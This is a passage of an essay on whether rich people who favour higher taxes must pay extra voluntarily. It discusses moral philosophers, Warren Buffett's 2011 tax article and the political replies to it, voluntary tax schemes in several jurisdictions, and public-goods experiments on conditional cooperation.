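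Many utilitarians would say that a person must keep helping until further help would burden her as much as it benefits others. People usually object that this is too demanding. Murphy thinks the real problem is that it is unfair to those who comply, because their burden grows whenever someone else shirks. He regards beneficence as a shared project. A book review of *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* explains that he therefore adds a condition that no one who complies should owe more than her fair share, which is the amount she would owe if everyone complied.

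Suppose ten people each take home £500,000 a year, and twenty families each need £14,700 a year to escape poverty. The total bill is £294,000. If all ten pay, each owes £29,400, enough for two families. Now suppose nine of the ten pay nothing.

Under the utilitarian principle, the tenth person owes the whole £294,000, ten times her fair share, because she would still have £206,000 left and £14,700 matters far more to a poor family than to her. On Murphy's view, she still owes £29,400, so two families escape poverty, eighteen do not, and she keeps £470,600. On the view Nagel took in 1975, she has no duty to give even the £29,400.

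Murphy's principle sets only an upper limit on what a person owes, so it doesn't let her wait until others pay. The tenth person owes just as much when the other nine default, because her money helps two families whether or not they pay. Edmundson likewise says that people owe their full share even if the state doesn't demand it and others aren't giving theirs. So a rich person still owes her own share when her peers don't pay, though she needn't make up the difference.

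A fair share depends on who counts as a peer. If twenty people rather than ten were rich enough to help, each would owe £14,700. But someone who campaigns for a particular tax can't easily complain that her share is unknowable, since she has proposed what people like her should pay.

The blog post *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) objects that the poor should not have to suffer for other people's failings either, and that they suffer far more than the donor would. This objection is hard to answer. Murphy could say that the eighteen families should complain about the nine who gave nothing, and he would be right about who deserves the blame. But suppose two adults are beside a pond where two children are drowning, and one adult walks away. Hardly anyone would think the other may go home after rescuing one child if she could easily rescue both.

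With poverty, unlike the pond, the nine may default again every year, and a person who always made up for them could end up taking on their duties for life. That is a reason to limit how much extra she must do, but not a reason to think she owes nothing extra when she could help all twenty families and still have £206,000 a year.

### Two arguments against the excuses

Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman think that even moderately rich egalitarians must give away their excess income, whether to the poor, to egalitarian campaigns or to the government. In *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't be so Rich*, they first argue that the usual excuses for not giving would also cancel the duty to work for just institutions. If a professor may keep her spare £45,000 because her gift would be too small to matter, she may also refuse to spend a day delivering leaflets for the Equality Party, which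 would matter much less. Her gift would help three families, while her leaflets will almost certainly not change the election. And if she may keep her money because she can't be sure that others will give, she may presumably refuse to campaign for the same reason.

Brennan and Freiman say that Rawlsians can't accept this result. But Valentini accepts much of it, since she allows people to do nothing for reform when others' inaction makes their efforts pointless. Rawlsians can also point out that delivering leaflets takes little time. A person who refuses to give £45,000 because of the cost can still have a duty to give up a Saturday. The argument therefore works better against excuses about futility and assurance than against excuses about cost.

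Their second argument is that the same excuses lead to unacceptable results in other questions of justice. They imagine an employer, Bess, in a country where the law permits racial discrimination. She turns applicants away because of their race and says that hiring fairly would not noticeably reduce the larger problem. She clearly acts wrongly. They add that Rawls himself did not think justice left such choices to the law. He held that churches may not burn heretics, and he would surely have said the same of a priest in a country where the law allowed it.

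A defender of the rich could object that Bess and the priest wrong particular people, while someone who keeps her salary merely fails to help. Brennan and Freiman answer this with another example. At a party, the host cuts a pie into a hundred very uneven slices, and 98 guests eat theirs at once. You still have a huge slice and Mary has a tiny one. When she asks you to share, it would be absurd to reply that the distribution will stay unfair whatever you do. Mary isn't starving, so her claim seems to rest on fairness rather than need.

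The pie example works against the excuse that giving makes no difference. But when you share a pie, you lose only some pie, whereas a professor who gives away £45,000 may also lose the house near the good school to a colleague who kept his money. You also did nothing to get the bigger slice, while many well-paid people believe they earned their income. Egalitarians can't say this as easily, because they already think a just society would leave them with much less.

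Pleasants is also unconvinced by Brennan and Freiman's comparison of rich egalitarians to people who knowingly hold stolen goods. Stolen goods were taken from their owner, but a rich egalitarian only passes up a chance to act alone on a principle that few others share. He also notes that Brennan and Freiman's conclusion depends on egalitarianism being true. If it is true, rich people who reject it have the same duty to give, and there are far more of them.

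### Does Cohen ask too much?

Many critics think Cohen's picture of a just society demands too much of people, an objection Pleasants discusses without fully endorsing. In that society, citizens must pursue the good of the worst off in their own economic choices as well as when they vote. Voting takes little time, but a duty to pursue an aim never ends, because one could always accept a lower salary, invest differently or give a little more, and nobody can say exactly how much is enough.

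Cohen's defenders reply that he allowed people a "personal prerogative", meaning permission to give their own interests some priority, and that he recognised special duties to family and friends. They add that a rich egalitarian in an unequal society has a natural point at which to stop giving, when she is left with what she would have under equality. For the professor, that clear but demanding limit is £30,000.

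Pleasants offers another reply, which compares economic justice with discrimination. Laws against racial and sexual discrimination have not ended it, and one common explanation is implicit bias, meaning attitudes people don't know they have. Many people now accept that they must change their own habits and reactions as well as obey those laws. Pleasants suspects that most of Cohen's critics accept this too, and he sees no obvious reason why individuals should have to do less for economic justice. One difference is that a person who gives away much of her income becomes worse off relative to those who keep theirs, while a person who overcomes a prejudice faces no such disadvantage.

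Edmundson objects that if a personal prerogative to live her own life permits the professor to keep the £45,000, that prerogative would also seem to make it unjust for the state to tax the money away, and then she should oppose the tax. Her best reply is that giving alone is a greater sacrifice than paying along with everyone else. That extra sacrifice might reduce what she has to give, but it can hardly reduce it to nothing.

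### When the gift works and when others undo it

Suppose that in one town the professor's £44,100 would lift twelve people out of poverty, as in the earlier calculation. In a second town, the welfare office would cancel out her gift by cutting the families' benefits, but a tax that paid for higher benefits would help them. None of these philosophers discusses her case, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

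| Position | Her gift lifts twelve people out of poverty | The welfare office undoes her gift |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel in 1975 | No duty to give | No duty to give |
| Valentini | Campaign if it isn't pointless, and give out of beneficence | Campaign if it isn't pointless, and help people in some other way |
| Macleod | Campaign and give something; giving the whole excess is better but optional | Campaign and give something to the cause |
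| Murphy | Give a fair share, but no more | Use a fair share where it does some good |
| Edmundson | Give what a just tax would take | No duty to make a futile gift, but a duty to find a substitute that works |
| Brennan and Freiman | Give away the excess | Give the excess to a cause that can use it |

Nozick would not let anyone force her in either town. In the first town, though, he would ask why she supports a tax to help these families but won't help them herself.

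In the second town, nobody thinks she must give money to families who will lose the same amount in benefits. The philosophers disagree about the first town, mostly about how much she should give. Everyone in the table except Nagel thinks she should give something when her gift does real good.

Real cases often fall between the two towns. If the office cut benefits by only 90 pence in the pound, her £44,100 would leave the families £4,410 better off. That does some good, but it is a poor use of the money if another charity could pass on all of it.

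Money is unusually easy to redirect. The professor can send her £44,100 to another town or country, so showing that one gift would fail seldom frees her from the duty to give. Someone who contributes by holding back has fewer alternatives. A driver who stays off Schelling's crowded turnpike can't use her restraint on a different road. She can still campaign for a limit on traffic, and she can promise to stay off the road if enough other drivers do the same.

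## Warren Buffett and the invitation to write a cheque

Warren Buffett, who was far richer than the imaginary professor with £45,000 to spare, famously asked the government to tax people like him more. He ran Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate that owns the insurer Geico and a large stake in Coca-Cola, and in early 2012 *Forbes* estimated his fortune at $39 billion.

### The article and the replies

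In August 2011 Buffett published "Stop Coddling the Super-Rich" in the *New York Times*. He wrote that he had paid $6,938,744 in federal tax for 2010, or about 17.4 percent of his taxable income, as the Associated Press (2012) later reported. The other 20 people in his office all paid a higher rate, according to The Forward's *Rich Jews for Tax Hikes*. Buffett explained that the very rich made most of their money from investments, which were taxed at only 15 percent, and paid almost nothing in payroll taxes, which fall on wages.

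Buffett asked Congress to raise rates immediately on taxable income above $1 million, including dividends and capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares). He wanted a further increase for people making $10 million or more. 6abc's *Buffett calls for more taxes on 'mega-rich'* (2011) reported that rates for 99.7 percent of taxpayers would stay the same. He said he had written his article for the twelve members of Congress who were looking for ways to cut the deficit by $1.5 trillion over ten years.

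The Fiscal Times also quotes Buffett as writing that most of the very rich people he knew "wouldn't mind being told to pay more in taxes". This support is conditional, since accepting a requirement to pay is different from offering to pay. Buffett never said that he or his friends wanted to pay more regardless of what other rich people did.

Some critics disputed his figures. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, found that people earning over $1 million paid 29 percent on average, while those earning $75,000 to $100,000 paid about 17 percent, according to WRVO (2011). Those were averages, though, and Democrats in Congress later said that a quarter of people earning over $1 million paid a lower rate than millions of middle-class families.

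Other critics ignored the figures and told Buffett to pay extra himself. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, tweeted that he was sure the "Treasury would take a voluntary payment for deficit reduction". The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans reject Buffett's tax argument* (2011) reported that a spokesman for Eric Cantor, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, asked why Buffett didn't "just do it". In September Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that if Buffett felt guilty he should "send in a check". The television host Neil Cavuto later told him to "pony up", according to a Fox News transcript (2012).

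Cornyn was right that the Treasury accepts donations. A 1961 law lets it take gifts to reduce the national debt, as Bickley (2011) explains in *Fund for “Gifts to the United States”*. In 2011 a donor could post a cheque or pay online.

### A box on the tax form

In September 2011 President Obama proposed the Buffett Rule, under which no household making over $1 million a year should pay a smaller share of its income in tax than middle-class families. Democrats later turned this into a minimum rate of 30 percent, phased in between $1 million and $2 million.

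Republicans answered in October with their own bill, the Buffett Rule Act. Senator John Thune and Representative Steve Scalise proposed a box on the income tax return for people who wanted to add a donation towards the national debt. BillTrack50's *Buffett Rule Act of 2011* lists Cornyn among the sponsors.

The Congressional Record's *Buffett Rule Act of 2012* (2012) contains much of the House debate on a version of the bill, held on 19 September 2012. Dave Camp, the Republican who opened the debate, complained that taxpayers had to look on page 88 of the instructions to learn how to donate, and then had to pay separately. With the box, he said, they could put their money where their mouth was. Sander Levin, a Democrat, replied that there was nothing wrong with the bill except its name. Chris Van Hollen, another Democrat, called it the "pretty please" bill. The House passed it unanimously,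 according to the Office of Senator John Thune (2013), but the Senate never considered it. Thune introduced it again in 2013.

Congress's tax estimators expected the box to reduce the debt by $135 million over ten years. Democrats said the real Buffett Rule would raise $46 billion or $47 billion, more than 300 times as much. So nobody in the debate had reason to think the box could replace the tax.

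Grover Norquist, who ran the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, supported the box for a different reason. Some states already had such a line on their forms and received almost nothing from it. Norquist concluded that rich people who called for higher taxes were posturing, and said the bill would call Buffett's bluff. But sincere conditional supporters also leave the box empty, so an empty box can't show who is bluffing.

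Levin responded by making the same charge against Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, who had paid less than 15 percent in tax in 2010 and could also have sent the government more. The reply was weak because Romney was not asking for higher taxes on people like himself.

### The offer to match

In a January 2012 interview with *Time*, Buffett offered to match every voluntary payment that a Republican member of Congress made towards the debt, and to pay three dollars for each dollar from McConnell. Fox News reported his remark that it restored his faith in human nature that people who had spent years in Washington still thought voluntary contributions could solve the deficit.

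The Patriotic Millionaires, a group of rich campaigners for higher taxes, had tried this before. In April 2011 Senator Orrin Hatch said that rich Democrats eager to pay more could write a cheque, and the group offered to match whatever he gave. ABC News' *Warren Buffett to Match Republicans' Tax Donations* (2012) reported that by January 2012 the group knew of no contribution from him. McConnell did not take up Buffett's offer either. His spokesman said that McConnell wanted a smaller government, and that he looked forward to Buffett matching cheques from people who did want higher taxes, including Obama and the Democrats in Congress.

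One Republican, Scott Rigell, a first-term congressman from Virginia, accepted Buffett's offer. He had already decided to give 15 percent of his salary to the Treasury, and he asked Buffett to match about $23,000 for 2011 and about $26,000 for 2012. Buffett agreed within a day and told him not to bother with proof of payment, as Loomis (2012) reported in *Buffett's first debt donation match*. On 23 January, Roll Call's *Heard on the Hill* (2012) described Rigell as the only sitting member to have given part of his salary back.

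Buffett promised to send his $49,000 around 20 April, after other members had time to join in. Fox Business' *Buffett Set to Match Congressman’s Donation to Debt* reproduced his letter, in which he said he hoped Republicans and Democrats would compete to give the most. The January reports record his promise but don't show that he paid.

The sums were tiny, but the offer let people test Buffett's sincerity, which the box on the tax form did not. Anyone can say "I'd pay if others did" and pay nothing as long as the others don't. Buffett named people who could meet his condition and said what he would owe if they did. Any Republican in Congress could have obliged him to pay by paying first. If he had then refused, his critics would have had good evidence that he was insincere. The one time somebody tested him, he agreed to more than he had offered, since he also matched a gift that Rigell had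 made before the offer.

It was an easy test for a man with $39 billion. If each of the roughly 290 Republicans in that Congress had given as much as Rigell did for 2012, Buffett would have owed about $7.5 million. That is more than his federal tax bill for 2010, but only about 0.02% of his fortune.

Buffett had also made the offer to the wrong people, since his support for the tax depended on other rich people paying it, not on contributions from politicians who opposed it. McConnell's spokesman had a point, because a senator who wants a smaller government can consistently keep his money. The offer embarrassed only those who had presented voluntary payments as a serious way to reduce the debt.

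A pledge among billionaires would have been a better test. Each could have promised to pay the Treasury an extra $5 million a year once 50 others had signed. Buffett was unusually well placed to organise this because in 2010 he and Bill Gates had launched the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise most of their wealth to charity. He was also happy to make conditional offers to his peers. When a Republican congressman asked to see his tax returns in 2011, he said he was eager to publish them if other very rich people would publish theirs.

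### Did Buffett owe the Treasury anything?

Critics who told Buffett to write a cheque had as many as three complaints: he paid nothing extra, he lawfully kept most of his gains out of taxable income, and he preferred to choose his own good causes.

Apart from the matching offer, Buffett never claimed to pay extra. Grabien's *Buffett Defends Not Paying Higher Rates He’s Calling for* quotes him telling PBS in 2017, "I do not send an extra $5 million to the Treasury." He said that he followed the law, and that doing so didn't mean he opposed changing it. A 30 percent minimum rate would have added roughly $5 million to his tax bill for 2010.

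According to *Tax Philanthropists* (Frank, 2012), Buffett did not volunteer to pay more because "not enough people would do it". That is a good reason to want a law, but it is a poor reason not to give, since each dollar given reduces government borrowing by a dollar whether or not anyone else gives. One person's gift would be small beside the total, and even Buffett's whole fortune would have paid the interest on the national debt for only about five weeks. But Cohen had already pointed out that a small share of a problem can still be worth dealing with.

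Buffett also couldn't say that giving on his own would cost him too much. In *Comments by Warren E. Buffett in conjunction with his annual contribution* (Buffett, 2021), he wrote that neither he nor his family had made any sacrifice, and that giving away money one will never use is the easiest deed in the world. Cohen's worries about the neighbours' bicycles and the house near the good school don't apply to someone that rich. Buffett's conduct was still consistent with his article because he had called for "shared sacrifice", not individual donations.

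The complaint about his untaxed gains is more damaging. American law taxes a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them, and Buffett rarely sold his. Berkshire also paid no dividends, which would have been taxable income. In 2021 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation that had obtained confidential tax records, compared the taxes of the 25 richest Americans with the growth in their wealth. Between 2014 and 2018, Buffett's fortune grew by $24.3 billion, while he reported $125 million of income and paid $23.7 million in tax. That was about 10 cents for every $100 he gained, the lowest rate of the 25. If Berkshire had paid an average dividend, he would have owed hundreds of millions of dollars in tax each year.

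The Council on Foreign Relations' *Buffett Wants to Pay Higher Taxes* had made a similar point about his 2011 proposal. Buffett owned 22 percent of Berkshire, and his share of its 2010 pre-tax profits was $4.2 billion. His personal taxable income was 0.9 percent of that, so the increase he proposed would not have applied to the other 99 percent. He would owe personal tax on those profits if he took them out of the company, but he had promised to give his shares away.

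The think tank and ProPublica drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. The think tank counted part of Berkshire's tax bill as Buffett's, so by its calculation he was already paying 29 percent on his share of the profits. ProPublica left out the company's taxes. In his reply to ProPublica, Buffett pointed out that Berkshire had paid about 1.5 percent of all American corporate taxes in 2019 and 2020, and that the vast majority of its shareholders supported its dividend policy.

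On either calculation, the tax he proposed would have cost him very little, so his support for it is weaker evidence that he was willing to bear a burden. His willingness would have been much harder to doubt if he had campaigned for a tax on unsold shares, which would have cost him billions. His proposal could still be a good tax, since it would have taken more from rich people who live on dividends or sell their shares.

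The third complaint is about his gifts to charity. By June 2021 Buffett had given $41 billion of Berkshire shares to five foundations. Tax deductions don't explain these gifts, because the law limits deductions and his taxable income was small. He wrote that he had saved only about 40 cents in tax for every $1,000 he gave, which comes to roughly $16 million in all. He deducted only about $3.5 million of the $2.86 billion he gave away in 2015 and said he would never deduct the rest, according to his statement in *Read Warren Buffett’s Response to Donald Trump About His Taxes* (Addady, 2016).

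Edward Zelinsky, a professor of tax law, argued on OUPblog in 2016 that Buffett's gifts saved him more tax in other ways. Because Buffett gave away shares instead of selling them and giving the cash, he never paid capital gains tax on their rise in value. If nearly all of the $2.86 billion was gain, a 20 percent tax on it would have been about $570 million. He also avoided federal gift tax and estate tax on the shares, though he wanted to keep the estate tax, which applies to large fortunes at death. Zelinsky proposed that all large estates pay some estate tax, even if the owners leave everything to charity. Until Congress required this, he said, Buffett and other big donors could make voluntary payments to the Treasury in place of the taxes they avoided.

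This is a better argument than Cornyn's, because Zelinsky held Buffett to something Buffett had said about himself. Buffett had credited his success partly to American schools and laws, and said, "The least I can do is help pay for all that." Someone who believes this has a reason to contribute now, without waiting for a new tax.

Buffett told ProPublica that his money would do more for society through philanthropy than if it went "to slightly reduce an ever-increasing U.S. debt". The professor's alternative to paying the Treasury was a holiday, whereas each dollar Buffett gave the Treasury would probably have meant a dollar less for the foundations. Murphy and Edmundson would both let a person send her share where it does more good, and Buffett gave away far more than his tax would have taken.

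His answer creates a difficulty for his own proposal, because if foundations use money better than the government does, other rich donors could ask why they should pay more tax. Buffett could reply that most rich people don't give nearly everything away, so the tax would mostly take money they would otherwise keep. He could add that a tax on all of them would pay for much more than a slight reduction in the debt. Still, he wanted Congress to decide how to spend more of rich people's money, while he chose where almost all of his own would go. He accepted part of this criticism in 2021, when he wrote that Congress should periodically review the tax treatment of charitable gifts.

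### Would all taxes become voluntary?

Neil Buchanan, an economist and law professor, thought that the demand for a cheque missed the point of taxation. In Verdict's *Voluntary Taxes?*, he noted that Buffett had never said he personally needed to pay more. Buffett had argued that the government should collect more money, and collect it from the rich. That is a claim about policy, and a donation from Buffett would not affect whether it is true.

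Buchanan then applied the critics' argument to existing taxes. Suppose a teacher supports the present income tax, under which she pays $8,000 a year. A critic could tell her that she is welcome to send the government $8,000 but should not force her choice on anyone else. The same reply works against any tax at any rate, so Buchanan says in *The Tax Debate is Getting Personal* that the argument has "no principled stopping point" until all taxes are voluntary. He thinks a country run that way would soon fail, because people would leave others to pay and the government could not plan projects that take decades.

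A conservative could answer that perhaps everyone should have to pay for courts and an army, but not for the extra spending that Buffett's tax would fund. That is a reasonable position, but it is about how much the government should raise, and whether Buffett voluntarily pays extra has no bearing on that.

One reader of Buchanan's column objected that by his logic a supporter of strict drink-driving laws could drive drunk. The comparison fails because a drunk driver endangers people however carefully everyone else drives, whereas the fairness of a tax depends partly on what other people with the same income pay. Buchanan thought it was enough that Buffett would pay more if everyone with his income did too.

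Buchanan also noticed that the critics had left nobody free to propose the tax, because they accused people who weren't rich of envy and rich people of hypocrisy. If a rich supporter did give everything away, Buchanan expected them to complain that he was imposing a saint's standards on everyone else. Primack (2011), in *Buffett*, made the same point at the time, joking that Buffett's opponents would ignore him until he donated a cargo plane full of gold to the tax authorities.

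Buchanan's argument defeats the claim that supporters of a tax should pay it themselves and leave others alone. It does not answer a critic who only doubts Buffett's sincerity, because such a critic need not hold any view on whether taxes should be compulsory. The matching offer answers that critic better, though it cost Buffett little.

### Buffett's last years

Congress rejected the 30 percent minimum in 2012 (Longo, 2025), but Buffett did not change his mind. In 2021 he told ProPublica that the tax code should change substantially and that huge inherited fortunes were bad for society. At Berkshire's annual meeting in May 2024 he predicted that the government might take a larger share of the company's earnings, and said "we'll pay it" (Hetzner, 2024).

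Buffett died on 1 December 2026, aged 96. Congress had still not enacted the rule named after him (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Warren Buffett built one of the world’s greatest fortunes*). He had pledged all his remaining Berkshire shares to philanthropy, and the federal estate tax does not apply to money left to charity.

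## What people do when they may pay extra

Anyone who wants to pay more tax than Buffett did can do that today. The US Treasury, Massachusetts, Arkansas and Norway have all accepted voluntary payments, and their records show how much they received.

### Four schemes that take extra tax

The Treasury has two accounts for gifts. The older one dates from 1843 and pays for general government spending, so donors cannot choose a purpose (Bureau of the Fiscal Service, *Gifts to the U.S. Government*). The other, which Senator Cornyn wanted Buffett to use, is for reducing the debt. People sent money before either account existed. *This obscure program lets Americans donate to help pay off the national debt* (Wong and Ma, 2023) traces the first known payment to about 1811, when somebody mailed $5. Another donor sent about $63 worth of gold in an envelope.

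It is now easy to give the Treasury extra money, and a reporter for Axios reached the final button in 80 seconds. Axios' *Venmo the Treasury to help pay Uncle Sam's debt?* (2025) counted $67.3 million in gifts towards the debt since late 1996. That is a little over $2 million a year, and the debt grows by that much in under a minute. The yearly totals vary widely because one rich donor can give more than everyone else combined. The record is $20 million in 1994, most of it from one person, while the whole country gave about $1 million in 2022.

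Recent gifts have been smaller still. The monthly figures WealthUp lists for December 2025 to July 2026 add up to about $471,000, or roughly $700,000 a year. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Combined Statement of Receipts, Outlays, and Balances of the United States Government* (2025) gives federal receipts of $5,235 billion for fiscal 2025. Gifts towards the debt bring in about one dollar for every $7.4 million the government collects in other ways.

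Giving rose after Buffett's article. In fiscal 2012, which began less than two months later, gifts reached $7.7 million with a month still to count, up from $3.3 million the year before (Government Executive, 2012). But a Treasury spokeswoman had no figures that could explain the increase. Most gifts were under $1,000 and many came from estates, so a few large bequests could have caused it.

Since 2002, the Massachusetts income tax return has let people choose to pay a rate of 5.85 percent, which was the ordinary rate before voters approved a cut in 2000. In 2013, when the ordinary rate was a little over 5.2 percent, 1,083 people chose to pay more, which raised about $250,000, according to New England Public Media. Roughly one taxpayer in 3,000 chose the higher rate, and the extra money was about 0.001 percent of the state's tax revenue.

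The average volunteer paid about $230 extra, which implies a taxable income of less than $40,000. Few of the 1,083 volunteers can have been rich, so the people campaigners most want to tax had hardly used the option. Some residents had reasons other than cost for not paying. One told the broadcaster that they probably wouldn't pay "unless I knew where the money was going."

In 2022 voters in the same state approved a compulsory surtax on high incomes. It takes an extra 4 percent of income above $1,107,750 in 2026, according to the Massachusetts Department of Revenue's *Massachusetts Tax Rates*, and has raised more than $2 billion a year, thousands of times as much as the optional rate. A state can therefore have a majority for taxing the rich even when almost nobody there volunteers to pay more. Most of the people who voted for the surtax will never pay it, so their votes are weak evidence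 of whether they would make a sacrifice themselves.

The Arkansas and Norwegian schemes began as retorts. Mike Huckabee, the Republican governor of Arkansas, opened the "Tax Me More" fund in 2001 for people who wanted the state to raise taxes instead of cutting spending. The fund received only token sums.

Norway's centre-right government launched its voluntary tax scheme in June 2017, three months before an election. The Labour leader, Jonas Gahr Støre, who was worth about $8 million, had complained that his taxes had fallen under that government. The finance minister, Siv Jensen, said that anyone who thought taxes were too low now had "the chance to pay more," but Støre did not take it. Bloomberg's *'Voluntary tax' plan fails miserably in Norway, as expected* reported that the scheme had raised the equivalent of $1,325 by late summer. That was roughly one krone for every 85 million of the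 935.6 billion kroner in taxes that the Norwegian Ministry of Finance expected from the mainland economy that year.

A Labour adviser called the scheme an election showcase and said it had cost more than it brought in. He had a point about the showcase, because if Støre had paid, he would have helped Jensen present taxation as a matter of personal taste, the view Støre was campaigning against. The option remained after the election. According to the Norwegian Tax Administration's *Voluntary tax payments that are larger than the assessed tax amount*, both people and companies can use it, but they must telephone first.

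### What rich people tell pollsters

Rich people sound much keener on higher taxes in polls. In 2011 Spectrem Group surveyed Americans with at least $1 million to invest, and 68 percent supported higher taxes on people who earn $1 million or more a year. In a 2019 CNBC survey of American millionaires, 60 percent backed Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on fortunes above $50 million. In late 2023 Survation polled more than 2,300 millionaires in G20 countries for the Patriotic Millionaires. Of these, 74 percent supported higher taxes on wealth and 58 percent supported a 2 percent annual tax on fortunes above $10 million.

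About 300,000 American tax returns reported income of $1 million or more in 2011. If those households had made all the gifts the Treasury counted for fiscal 2012, they would have given an average of about $25 each. The 68 percent figure measures support for higher taxes, not willingness to give voluntarily, so the gap between it and $25 is less damning than it looks.

Many people in these surveys supported taxes that they would not owe themselves. A person with $1 million in investments rarely earns $1 million a year and almost never owns $50 million. A dentist with $2 million saved could support all three of the American and international proposals that set a specific threshold and owe nothing under any of them. The surveys therefore overstate how many rich people support higher taxes on themselves.

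The surveys also leave out the most important question here, which is whether respondents would pay if others like them did, and then whether they would pay alone. Even if the surveys had included it, answering would have cost respondents nothing. Economists have found a way to ask both parts with real money.

### Asking how much people would give

Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published the standard design in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001). They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens worth money. A student could keep a token or put it into a group project that paid 0.4 tokens to each member. A contributed token therefore cost its owner 0.6 tokens and gave the group 1.6. If all four students gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens. If only one gave everything and the others gave nothing, that student ended with 8 and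 the others with 28 each. This is the additive version of the common fund, with smaller numbers.

Each student made two decisions. The first was how many tokens to contribute. For the second, the student filled in a table with 21 rows, writing down how much they would contribute if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. The experimenters then picked one member of each group at random. The other three contributed the amounts from their first decisions, and the chosen member contributed the amount their table listed for that average. Since any row could count, a student who wrote down a generous amount risked having to contribute it.

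Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, meaning that they gave more when the others gave more. Most of them gave somewhat less than the average they were responding to. Thirteen students were free riders who wrote zero in every row. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about half of their tokens, then less as it rose further. The remaining three followed no clear pattern.

In *Conditional Cooperation* (2018), Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled the later studies that used this method. Among more than 7,000 participants, about 60 percent were conditional cooperators and about a fifth were free riders. The original experiment was small, but later studies have largely reproduced its main result.

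The voluntary tax schemes resemble the row for zero, where others contribute nothing. Someone who looks at the Massachusetts form and assumes that hardly anyone else will pay extra is in effect filling in that row. Free riders write zero there, and most conditional cooperators write zero or close to it. The two groups separate only in the rows where others contribute more, and average contributions to a scheme that almost nobody uses never reach those levels.

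Conditional cooperation also tends to decay. Suppose a group has no free riders, but each member gives 80 percent of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens each, they give 8 in the second round and about 1.3 in the tenth. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) found that such imperfect matching helps explain why contributions usually fall when people play repeatedly. So a voluntary scheme could collapse even if most people were willing to contribute at first.

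Some biologists doubt that the tables measure willingness at all. In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play with computers, which gained nothing from anyone's generosity. Many participants still gave more when the computers gave more. They can't have done it out of fairness to the computers, so some probably misunderstood the game or copied what they saw.

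This is a serious problem for the exact percentages, but less of one for the claim that conditional cooperators exist, because people behave in similar ways outside the laboratory. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia, in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010). The groups with more conditional cooperators, as measured in an experiment, had healthier forests. Conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrol to catch people who broke the rules. They were giving up their own time to make a rule bind others, which is good evidence that they wanted the rule.

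### When one person gives first

If so many people respond to what others give, someone who gives first might lead others to give too. A lone gift would then achieve more than it does directly, whereas in the offset version of the common fund it would achieve less.

In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (2003), Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden tested whether people follow an example of restraint, rather than of giving. Participants could earn money from an investment that harmed everyone in their group. In some rounds, one member chose first and the others saw the choice. When that leader set a good example, the others put about 13 percent less into the harmful investment than they did without a leader, which left most of the harm in place.

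People who contribute first have more influence when they know something the others don't. In *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (2007), Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund had pairs of people contribute to a project whose value varied. When only the first person knew the value, the second tended to copy the first, and contributions rose. When both knew it, having one person go first made no clear difference. The second person seems to have treated the first contribution mainly as information about whether the project was worth it.

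Fundraisers have found larger effects. *Matched Fundraising* (2011), by Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul, describes an experiment in which the Bavarian State Opera in Munich wrote to its customers to raise money for a children's project. Some letters mentioned that a donor had already given €60,000. People who gave in response to those letters gave €132 on average, compared with €74 among those whose letters did not mention the gift. But the share of people who gave hardly changed.

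The opera also tried using the €60,000 to match other people's gifts, as Buffett had offered to do for Republicans in Congress. Customers gave less of their own money than when the letter only announced the €60,000 gift. A person who wants others to pay may therefore do better to pay first and tell them.

Information about ordinary people has weaker effects. In *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior* (2004), Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier reported a trial at the University of Zurich, which asks its students every semester to contribute to two funds for students in need. Some students read that 64 percent of others had contributed in the past, and some read that 46 percent had. About 77 percent of the first group gave, and about 75 percent of the second. Most had given before and would have given again whatever they read.

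These results suggest that Buffett could have raised some extra money by paying first, but far less than a tax would raise. A donor whose gift brings in another 13 percent, or even another 80 percent, has a better reason to give than the direct effect alone provides. But the Treasury starts from a few thousand small gifts at most, so even 80 percent more would still be almost nothing.

### Reading an empty box

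People who say they support higher taxes may pay nothing extra for at least four reasons. Some don't mean it. Some would pay if others did. Others, like Buffett, think a charity would use the money better, and many have never heard of the option. The last explanation is plausible for gifts to the Treasury, since Wong and Ma report that it doesn't advertise its gift accounts. It is weaker in Massachusetts, where the choice is on the tax form.

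A low total can't show how common each kind is, but changing the scheme could.

| Reason for not paying | Change that should raise payments | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | None, unless payment becomes compulsory | Refusal to sign a conditional pledge counts against sincerity |
| Conditional cooperation | A pledge that binds only once enough others have signed | Signers will pay if others do |
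| Preference for charity | A choice of what the money pays for | Extra payments show that the purpose mattered |
| Ignorance | A letter to a random half of taxpayers | Any difference between the halves comes from the letter |

In *Giving to Government* (2011), Sherry Xin Li, Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and colleagues let students divide real money between themselves and either a charity or a government body that worked on the same kind of problem. The students gave to both, but gave more to the charities. So people will sometimes give money to a government, and part of the Treasury's difficulty in attracting donations is that donors prefer other recipients.

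The conditional pledge is the most useful of these designs, but it needs a threshold that people think it might reach. If it took effect only once every millionaire in America had signed, an insincere person could sign without expecting to pay. Someone might also refuse for a decent reason, such as Støre's wish not to help a government that wanted to embarrass him.

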